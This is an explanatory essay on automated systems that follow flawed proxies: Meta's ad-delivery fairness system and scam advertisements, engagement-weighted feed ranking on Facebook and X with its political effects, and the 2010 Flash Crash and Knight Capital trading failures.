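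When the system detects a gap, it raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users. In the hypothetical auction above, a 10% higher bid for Ann would raise the timber job's total value from 0.033 to 0.036, enough to beat the shoes. The system does not receive Ann's own race or sex. It uses a numerical summary of her as a viewer and the latest measurement of the gap, for which Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The bid changes counteract the predictions of who will click but do not alter them.

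Under the targets in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023), variance had to be 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered, and by estimated race for 81.0%, by the end of that year. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta pays, checks the results using data that Meta supplies. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that Guidehouse had confirmed compliance. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc* lists five Guidehouse reports by the end of 2024.

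Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran each advertisement twice, once declared as housing to turn the system on and once undeclared. Because Meta forbids undeclared housing advertisements, they promoted things like golf, hair products and university courses. In all 18 comparisons by race, variance exceeded 10% without the system and fell below 10% with it. They couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements the system had adjusted, which may make those advertisements look closer to the target than they were.

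Meta's system made delivery more even, but with it on, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.0%. In four of the six hair-product tests, the gap between the two groups compared narrowed while both saw less of the advertisement. The researchers also tested their own approach, budget-splitting. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at lower cost, which means that much of the extra cost came from Meta's design.

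Meta extended the system to job and credit advertisements, though no court required it to, and the system seems to do much less there. Without the system, 60–65% of the people who saw the hair-product advertisement were Black. Declaring it as a housing advertisement cut that share to 43–44%, but declaring it as a job or credit offer cut it only to 55–60%. The evidence is thin because it comes from one advertisement tested on three audiences.

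The settlement's measure of success is itself a proxy and, as earlier examples would suggest, it has gaps. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that it counts views instead of people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times scores as perfectly even. The measure also gives a tiny campaign the same weight as a huge one. Using a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could meet the 81% target for race while exempting the largest 19% of advertisements, which account for 79% of all views. The calculation does not show that Meta did this.

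The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended that oversight, Meta now decides for itself how much the system should do.

Employers and Meta each choose part of what the software rewards, so whether the skewed delivery came from a misspecified objective depends on whose objective is meant. An employer that wants the best applicants but asks for clicks has chosen a poor proxy, and would have its own reasons to change it after learning that nine in ten viewers were men. For an employer that only wants cheap clicks, the software worked as intended, and the harm fell on the people who never saw the vacancy. One could find out which kind of employer is more common by giving employers a breakdown of who saw their advertisements and offering them a more even audience at a 12% higher price.

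For Meta, the case looks mainly like external harm. Ali and colleagues published their findings in April 2019, but Meta launched its remedy for housing only in January 2023, after the government had sued. Meta's voluntary extension of the remedy to jobs and credit is some evidence against this reading. Its conduct since June 2026 would be better evidence than either. If Meta has kept the system at full strength on housing advertisements without court oversight, it probably wants advertisements delivered evenly for its own reasons.

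### Scam advertisements

Fraudsters bid in the same auctions as other advertisers. In November 2025 Reuters began publishing articles about them based on internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints these articles. In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams, illegal casinos, and banned goods such as prohibited medical products. In another document, Meta estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, more than four for each daily user. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these, or roughly an eighth of a cent per showing.

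Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective picture and that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025.

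Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster. According to the documents, Meta banned only advertisers rated at least 95% likely to be fraudsters. Out of 20 advertisers rated at exactly 95%, about 19 would be fraudsters and one would be honest. If Meta could only ban them or leave them alone, the threshold would suit a company that considered one false positive (a wrongly banned business) as bad as 19 fraudsters left in operation.

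In 2024, Meta introduced a middle option: charging suspected fraudsters extra to win an auction, so that they would win fewer. Meta also earned more from each scam advertisement that still won. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall, which suggests that the surcharge was not simply a way to profit from fraud.

According to the documents, people who clicked on a scam advertisement were also likely to see more of them, because Meta's software treated the click as a sign of interest. Under the auction formula, if one click triples the predicted chance that a person will click on similar advertisements, it also triples the scammer's effective bid for that person. Even if a surcharge halved that bid, it would still be higher than before the click. As a result, the people most likely to fall for a fraud tend to see the most fraud, without anyone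 planning it.

Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, saw a related effect when he placed test advertisements that promised returns of 10% a week. Meta's AI tool generated ten alternative versions, including one that asked whether readers were tired of living pay cheque to pay cheque. It offered to run them all and spend the money on whichever performed best. Horwitz declined, and his own version reached more than 20,000 users.

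A document from February 2025 limited the revenue that the team vetting advertisers could cost Meta to 0.15% of the total, or about $135 million over half a year, though Stone said this was not a hard limit. Meta planned a much larger cut in the share of revenue from prohibited advertisements, from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. The limit could still have allowed a cut of that size, because when Meta removes a scam from an auction, the runner-up takes its place and pays for it, so Meta loses only the difference between the two payments.

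Chinese companies can advertise on Facebook to people abroad, and Meta calculated that 19% of its revenue from them came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. After Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, became involved, Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

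Taiwan had more success by requiring Meta to verify every advertiser's identity and threatening large fines if it refused. Meta's staff calculated that the penalties would exceed its entire profit there, and Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scams in advertisements fell by 96%, though it had also introduced its own AI scanning and a reporting portal. Meta found in tests that its software then showed many of the blocked advertisements more often in other countries, which moved the harm there and recovered much of the lost revenue. Meta estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of revenue, and decided against it.

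Legal action followed within weeks of the first article. Two US senators asked the securities regulator and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. In December 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, alleging that it knowingly exposed users to fraud and profited from it. Meta strongly disputes the allegations. The European Commission sent Meta a formal request for information about scam advertisements. Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations of its law.

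Meta's tolerance of scams looks like external harm. Its staff measured the problem and knew of remedies that worked. According to one document, the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from the scam advertisements carrying the most legal risk would almost certainly exceed the cost of any regulatory settlement. Stone denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced. The planned reductions give his denial some support, but they don't explain why Meta gave up an effective programme in China.

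The extra scams shown to people who had clicked on one are harder to classify. A click on a scam is a bad proxy for what the user wants, and possibly for what Meta wants, since people who lose their savings may leave Facebook or stop trusting its advertisements. Meta could test this by hiding suspected scams from a random group of users for a year and comparing the revenue from that group with the revenue from everyone else. If the protected users brought in more money, rewarding clicks on scams would be a mistake even commercially. If they brought in less and Meta left the software as it was, the harm would be external. Internal records might settle the matter sooner if they show whether anyone proposed excluding clicks on suspected scams from the predictions, and why Meta agreed or refused.

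## Engagement ranking on Twitter and Facebook

Facebook and Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) choose which ordinary posts to show much as Meta chooses advertisements, by predicting how each user will react. But nobody bids to place an ordinary post, so each company has to decide for itself how much a like, a reply or a share is worth.

### How a weighted sum orders a feed

The software starts with a pool of candidate posts. For each one, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the chance that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results and ranks the posts by their totals:

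score = (chance of a like × weight on likes) + (chance of a reply × weight on replies) + …

The model learns the chances from data, but people at the company set the weights. Twitter published its weights in 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, said no major platform had done this before. Social Media Today lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet (sharing the post with one's own followers) and 13.5 for a reply. In an early reading reproduced by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, twice the Social Media Today figure. Twitter updated the file soon after releasing it, which may explain the difference.

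Suppose the software is ranking two posts for a user named Priya, both from accounts she follows. One is a friend's photograph of a puppy, which she has a 20% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to. The other is a complaint about cyclists, which she has a 4% chance of liking and a 3% chance of replying to. These percentages are invented. The weight on a like is 0.5 throughout.

| Weight on a reply | Photograph's score | Complaint's score | Shown first |
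|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 (Twitter in 2023) | 0.235 | 0.425 | Complaint |
| 5 (X in August 2026) | 0.150 | 0.170 | Complaint |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.080 | Photograph |

Priya is five times as likely to like the photograph as the complaint, but the complaint can still rank first because she may want to argue with it, and the formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one. If the weight on a reply falls below 4, the photograph ranks first, even though Priya and the posts stay the same.

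The 2026 weight comes from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of X's public code. It points out that the weight on a reply is high partly because people reply to posts much less often than they like them, so a reply needs a larger weight to affect the ranking. The ratio of the two weights therefore doesn't show how much X values each. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X changed its code in July 2026 to favour posts from people who follow each other. According to JOPR, the change raises the weight on a reply from 5 to 20 for such posts. If Priya and her friend follow each other, the photograph scores 0.300 and goes first.

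### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made a similar change in 2018. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and users had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on leaked internal documents, reports that Facebook's staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. They never established the cause of the decline, but they suspected that video and other professional content was part of it.

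Mosseri (2018), then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that, as a remedy, the feed would favour posts that people were likely to discuss with friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more from it, and cited research that passive watching was worse for well-being than interacting.

Facebook's staff had a little over a month to decide how to measure "meaningful social interactions". They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and combined the answers with experiments on users, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the documents. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment, meaning one of roughly five words or more, earned 30. Facebook could multiply the total by 0.5 if the people involved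 had only a group in common, or by 0.3 if they were strangers. A significant comment from a stranger therefore still earned nine points, even if it was rude. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is a wrong-concept error, because a long quarrel with a stranger scores well even though most people wouldn't call it meaningful.

The change achieved much of what Facebook wanted commercially. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz, citing a later internal note, reports that time spent looking at the News Feed rose during 2018, as did revenue. Both reports could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook.

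In repeated surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. A BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But that November a Facebook researcher found the same pattern in Facebook's own data. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher also looked at 13 other publishers and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

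Political parties adapted too. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Spain, Taiwan and India.

The clearest evidence about the weights concerns the "angry" emoji, which Facebook counted as five likes in 2017, according to the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse and low-quality news. Managers rejected proposals to treat anger differently from other reactions, and cut the emoji's weight to zero only in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were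 as active on Facebook as before.

Some of Facebook's failures had simpler causes. Until the same update, a comment containing only a full stop counted as 15 likes. Facebook also tried to suppress harmful posts by halving their scores, but its programmers had set no upper limit on scores. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even after the cut. The missing limit was closer to an implementation fault than to a bad objective.

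Zuckerberg argued in 2021, in a statement reprinted in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*, that a company putting profit first would not have made a change that it knew would reduce time spent. The documents only partly support this. Facebook did accept that people would spend less time on the site, but partly to stop a decline in comments and original posts, which its staff considered vital to the business. A Facebook spokesman also said that US partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is a fair objection to blaming the feed for polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't address whether the 2018 change made political posts angrier.

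### Asking users about the posts Twitter chose

Facebook changed its ranking and much else at the same time, so its documents don't isolate the effect of ranking. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) isolated that effect on Twitter. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected and hid the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, while the researchers fetched the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. A survey then showed users both sets in random order.

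The users rated the emotions each post expressed and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also rated how partisan the post was, whether it was hostile to their political opponents (the out-group) and how it made them feel about each side. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's choices and the chronological posts, in standard deviations of the chronological posts' ratings. If those ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 in anger would mean the algorithm's average choice was angrier than about 68% of chronological posts.

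| What users rated | Effect of Twitter's algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all posts | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all posts | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the political out-group | +0.24 |
| Feelings towards the out-group | −0.17 |
| Feelings towards the reader's own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
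| Wanting to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but on politics they preferred the chronological posts. The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 rate the posts, and its ratings showed the same pattern. This makes it less likely that users' politics distorted the results.

Users' choice to follow angry accounts can't explain these differences, because the chronological feed used for comparison came from the accounts they followed. The comparison may even understate the algorithm's effect, since past rankings have influenced whom people follow and what authors write, and therefore what appears in the chronological feed. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and participants rated 20 posts in a row, which is not how people normally read Twitter.

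Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same posts. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's, but almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and posts by political opponents became rarer. Users felt no warmer towards those opponents after reading this feed than after reading the algorithm's.

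When two posts had the same score, choosing the less hostile one instead of picking at random greatly reduced hostility without showing users more posts from their own side. Both results come from re-sorting only about 20 posts per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already picked. A platform could search thousands of posts for civil ones from the other side.

### Experiments on political attitudes

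Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after reading a post. Several experiments have tested whether changing people's feeds for longer periods alters their attitudes more generally. Most measure affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers often ask people to rate each party from 0 to 100 degrees, then take the difference.

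During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political posts, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. They also found no effect on attitudes in related tests that removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources.

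The experiments on X used different designs. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) kept the algorithm but used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 US users to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people. Some moved constructive posts up, one also moved abusive posts down, and others added news or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties.

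| Experiment | What changed | Duration | Affective polarisation | Other political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and academics, 2020 | Algorithm off | Up to three months | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | Ten days | Fell by about 2 degrees | – |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | Seven weeks | No detectable effect | More conservative |
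| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | Seven weeks | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | Six months | Fell by about 1.5 degrees | No effect on support for partisan violence |

The asymmetry that Gauthier and colleagues found helps explain Meta's null result. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who were switched also began following more conservative activists. Users switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed kept following the same accounts, so they still saw much of the same material. Leaving the algorithm after years of use therefore does not give people the feed they would have had if they had never used it.

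This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may respond differently from other people. The conservative shift is also weak evidence about engagement ranking in general. X's algorithm showed users more conservative posts, but it is unclear from the experiment whether that came from the weights on reactions, from what was popular on X that summer or from its owner's preferences.

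Switching off Twitter's algorithm did not reduce polarisation, even though the algorithm selected more hostile posts and moving hostile posts down reduced polarisation on X. The most likely reason is that a chronological feed still contains plenty of hostility from the accounts people follow, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down regardless of who wrote them. The effects are small in any case. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree reduction with an average US increase of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so six months of better ranking undid about two and a half years of that trend.

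None of these experiments could detect what the Polish party described. They changed the feeds of a few thousand volunteers, or of a sample of Meta's users, while politicians and publishers kept writing for everyone else. If engagement ranking does most of its political damage by changing what people write, experiments on individual readers will miss most of that damage.

### A poor proxy for whom?

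Engagement ranking benefits platforms in the short term. In Twitter's own randomised tests, people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin cite a Facebook employee who wrote in 2018 that usage dropped immediately wherever the company turned ranking off. The same employee argued that ranking let people add "friends" they barely knew with no drawback, which discouraged them from sharing anything personal. If that is right, ranking increased viewing but reduced the personal posts that Facebook was trying to revive.

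There is less evidence on whether people stay, and it is less favourable to the 2018 metric. By April 2018 the metric was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook each day on Android phones. By early 2019 Facebook's ranking team had concluded that raising it no longer increased visits. In April 2020 Facebook's staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but Zuckerberg would not accept a "material tradeoff" with the metric, a refusal that may have been a mistake even on commercial grounds. Facebook had introduced the metric to improve well-being and make its business healthier, but was now protecting it as a goal in itself.

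Stray and colleagues provide the longest independent test. On average, their five rankings cut active use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2, but raised it on X by 0.32. The researchers expect these effects to last, because users seem to take about three months to adjust to a change. X could apparently have made its users less polarised while gaining some of their time, whereas Facebook would have lost a little. But participants reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms, and the extension changed only what they saw on desktop computers. Six months is also too short to test whether people would drift away over years, as Facebook originally feared. A platform could test this by leaving a random group of users on a different ranking for several years and counting how many still used it.

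Engagement is a tolerable proxy for what users want in general, but a bad one for political content, where Twitter's algorithm served them worse than showing the latest posts would have. Platforms have only a weak reason to correct this if annoyed users stay and keep scrolling. Where correcting it would reduce revenue or the time users spend on the platform, the damage to users and to political debate is an external harm.

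Counting the angry emoji in its ranking was a misspecified objective, since Facebook lost no activity when it stopped. The company still took three years to stop, including more than a year after its own data scientists had confirmed the problem. A deployer acting in its own interest can therefore be slow to correct even an error that it loses nothing by fixing.

Platforms also have to keep adjusting their ranking weights because people learn to tailor their posts to them. Facebook was already demoting posts that begged for comments in 2018. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of X's code by a user named Mick in late 2026, reports that X has added labels for posts that fish for replies. The code describes a rule that gives such posts no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that X had switched it on.

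## Automated selling in the 2010 Flash Crash

A trading program that follows a poor proxy can do damage in minutes, whereas a social media company has months to notice that its ranking formula favours the wrong posts. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell 5–6% in under five minutes, with no news to explain it, and recovered nearly all of the loss soon afterwards. According to the official account, the trigger was a program that calculated how much to sell by counting recent trades.

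### What the selling program did

That account comes from a September 2010 joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. A fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, so someone who has sold it gains when the index falls. Each contract was worth about $55,000, and the whole order about $4.1 billion.

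The company gave the job to a program designed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The program followed this fixed rule and did not learn, so few people would now call it AI, but it is still a clear case of an automated system acting on a proxy. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the 9% limit was meant to stop the program from trading too aggressively.

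The limit failed because volume can rise without any new buyers who want to keep the contracts. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. Fast traders buy some of these and trade them among themselves until volume reaches 100,000 contracts a minute. The program now sells 9,000 a minute, although no such buyers have arrived.

How far this feedback goes depends on how many trades each sale sets off. A simple model is:

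program's sales next minute = 9% × (other volume + trades per sale × program's sales this minute)

The table uses invented figures to show the level sales eventually reach if other volume stays at 20,000 contracts a minute. "Trades per sale" includes the program's own sale.

| Trades per sale | Program's sales per minute | Total volume per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,978 | 21,978 |
| 5 | 3,273 | 36,364 |
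| 10 | 18,000 | 200,000 |
| 12 | Grow every minute | Grows every minute |

The tipping point is 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11 trades per sale. Below that, sales level off, though possibly at a very high level. Above it, they keep growing until the order is complete, buyers run out or someone stops the program.

The regulators found that fast traders did pass contracts around in this way. In 14 seconds just before the market reached its low, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The fund company sold its contracts in about 20 minutes on 6 May. It had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar number, using both human judgment and programs that considered price and time.

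Volume measures how often contracts change hands. The market's capacity to absorb sales depends on how many contracts people will buy and keep near the current price. The two usually rise together, because busy markets attract buyers, but that afternoon they moved in opposite directions. In a 2014 draft of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that volume per minute during the crash and recovery was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. But by 2:45 p.m., buy orders waiting in the E-mini market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Using volume as a guide was a wrong-concept error, in Pan and colleagues' terms.

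At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then rose, but many individual shares were still falling. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, give the example of the consultancy Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and returned to $39.51 a minute later. Over 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' starting prices. Many came from small investors, some of whom had left standing instructions to sell if the price fell below a certain level.

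The fund company misspecified its program's objective. It wanted protection at a reasonable price, but the program sold heavily into a collapsing market. The same rule caused external harm to the small investors, although the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

### What the fast traders did

Many people blamed the crash on high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within thousandths or millionths of a second. In a survey the following month, over 80% of US financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main cause. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) cites estimates that such firms accounted for roughly 55% of US share trading by 2016.

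Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with confidential records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. The records identify the buying and selling accounts and show which side accepted a price the other had already offered. From more than 15,000 accounts, the researchers picked out those that traded regularly but held few contracts for most of each day and at the end of it. They classed the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200, as market makers.

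Before the crash, the 16 fast accounts accounted for about 34% of trading volume. They were especially active just before prices moved. They bought 34% of the contracts that traded at sellers' best price, but 58% of the last 100 before that price rose. In effect, they took the last contracts at the old price before slower traders could.

On 6 May, high-frequency traders first bought as prices fell. Shortly before the pause in trading, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices dropped further. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, much the same as on previous days, and market makers' holdings never exceeded 1,500. Meanwhile, investors reducing their holdings for the day sold nearly 34,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought. Other traders bought most of the difference. Many of them were probably buying cheap futures while selling the equivalent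 shares, which would have spread the fall to the stock market.

The researchers also compared high-frequency traders' holdings with price changes, second by second. The relationship was almost the same during the fall as on the three calmer days, whereas the market makers' behaviour changed. In the 2014 draft, the researchers conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders traded as usual, and their holdings were far too small to explain the imbalance or to absorb it. In the published version, the researchers draw no causal conclusion from the comparison, because prices and holdings affect each other.

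Fast traders can make a crash worse without changing their behaviour. As the 2014 draft argues, taking the last contracts at each price may do little harm when there are plenty of buyers at the next price down, but it speeds up a fall when there are few. The fast traders also produced much of the volume to which the selling program was responding. The evidence shows that they contributed to the fall without a malfunction or a change of strategy. It can't show what would have happened without them, or who withdrew offers to buy, because the records cover only completed trades.

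Outsiders can't easily check the results either, because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after the researchers released their first findings. The joint report's account of the E-mini market drew partly on an early draft of the study, so the report doesn't independently confirm the results.

### Rival explanations

The order for 75,000 contracts was about 14 times the roughly 5,500 that fast traders and market makers were willing to hold between them. Many practitioners and academics thought it too small to cause such a fall because it was only 1.5% of the 5.1 million E-mini contracts traded that day. They mistook trading volume for the amount the market could absorb, and the program used volume in the same mistaken way.

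The program sold about 35,000 contracts while prices were falling and the other 40,000 after the pause, mostly while prices were rising, so its sales cannot have set the price alone. Whether they pushed it down must have depended on how many buyers were present. A full explanation therefore has to account for why buyers disappeared and then returned.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, suggest that the link between the Chicago and New York markets broke. Normally, if E-minis become cheaper than a fund holding the same shares, traders buy the E-minis and sell the fund until the prices match. This lets a large seller in Chicago reach buyers in New York indirectly. If those traders stop, the seller has only the buyers in Chicago, and selling becomes extremely expensive. The researchers call their evidence suggestive. Their explanation is compatible with the official account,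 since it shows why a large order might do much more damage on one day than on another.

Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 began arriving late as the crash began, so traders may have seen outdated prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started to label the reports as late, and the recovery began immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the data, then returned when the labels showed them what was wrong. Frantic trading may instead have caused the delays. Aldrich and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary.

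The best-known rival explanation concerns Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. In April 2015 the CFTC alleged that Sarao had contributed to the conditions behind the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's program typically placed four to six very large sell orders, each at least three or four price steps above the best offer. The program moved the orders as the price moved, so almost nobody could buy from them. The orders made it look as if many people wanted to sell, which lowered the price, and Sarao could then buy at the lower price.

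On 6 May the program ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the market. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing and admitted gains of at least $12.8 million over about five years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), the original charges carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison, but Sarao had helped the government identify other cheats, and the judge imposed a year of home detention.

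The large sale explains the crash better than Sarao's orders do, although his orders may have helped make the market fragile. He cancelled the program's orders at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, a minute or two before the steepest fall began. The court order covers manipulation on at least 12 days, and the market crashed on only one of them. Aldrich and colleagues examined the waiting orders at one-millisecond intervals and found that imbalances as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no effect on later prices. They consider it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash, though they can't rule out that some other program was watching for such imbalances. Sarao's spoofing was an external harm, because his program did what he wanted at other traders' expense.

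### Knight Capital, an implementation fault

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The cause, which the SEC described in an October 2013 order, had little to do with what Knight wanted its software to do.

Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that opened that morning. The code reused an on-off switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician installed the new code on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth, so when customers' orders reached that server, the switch turned on Power Peg.

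Power Peg split large orders into small ones and was supposed to stop once the large order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, and had not retested Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending small orders after the large orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

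Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

Installing the code correctly would have prevented Knight's failure, whereas the 2010 selling program would have made the same sales even if installed perfectly. Knight's failure is therefore weak evidence that a business's measure of success determines how its systems fail. A hospital or an airline could make the same mistake with an old switch. Finance mainly affected the speed and size of the loss, because each faulty order became a binding trade within a fraction of a second.

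### Trading halts and pre-trade checks

The Chicago exchange's five-second pause was already in place in 2010. It starts when a chain of automatic sales would push the price too far, which for the E-mini then meant six index points. Traders can place, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades occur until an auction sets a new opening price.

Later that month the SEC worked with the exchanges on similar pauses for individual shares, which began in June. A stronger system began replacing them in 2013. It sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies, and blocks trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Such a band would have blocked one-cent trades in Accenture.

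It is less clear whether pauses calm a market. In their 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues recommend pauses because they give slower buyers time to arrive, and cite the five-second pause as an example. Aldrich and colleagues point out that the labels on late trade reports appeared just after that pause and could have caused the recovery instead. Evidence from one event is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

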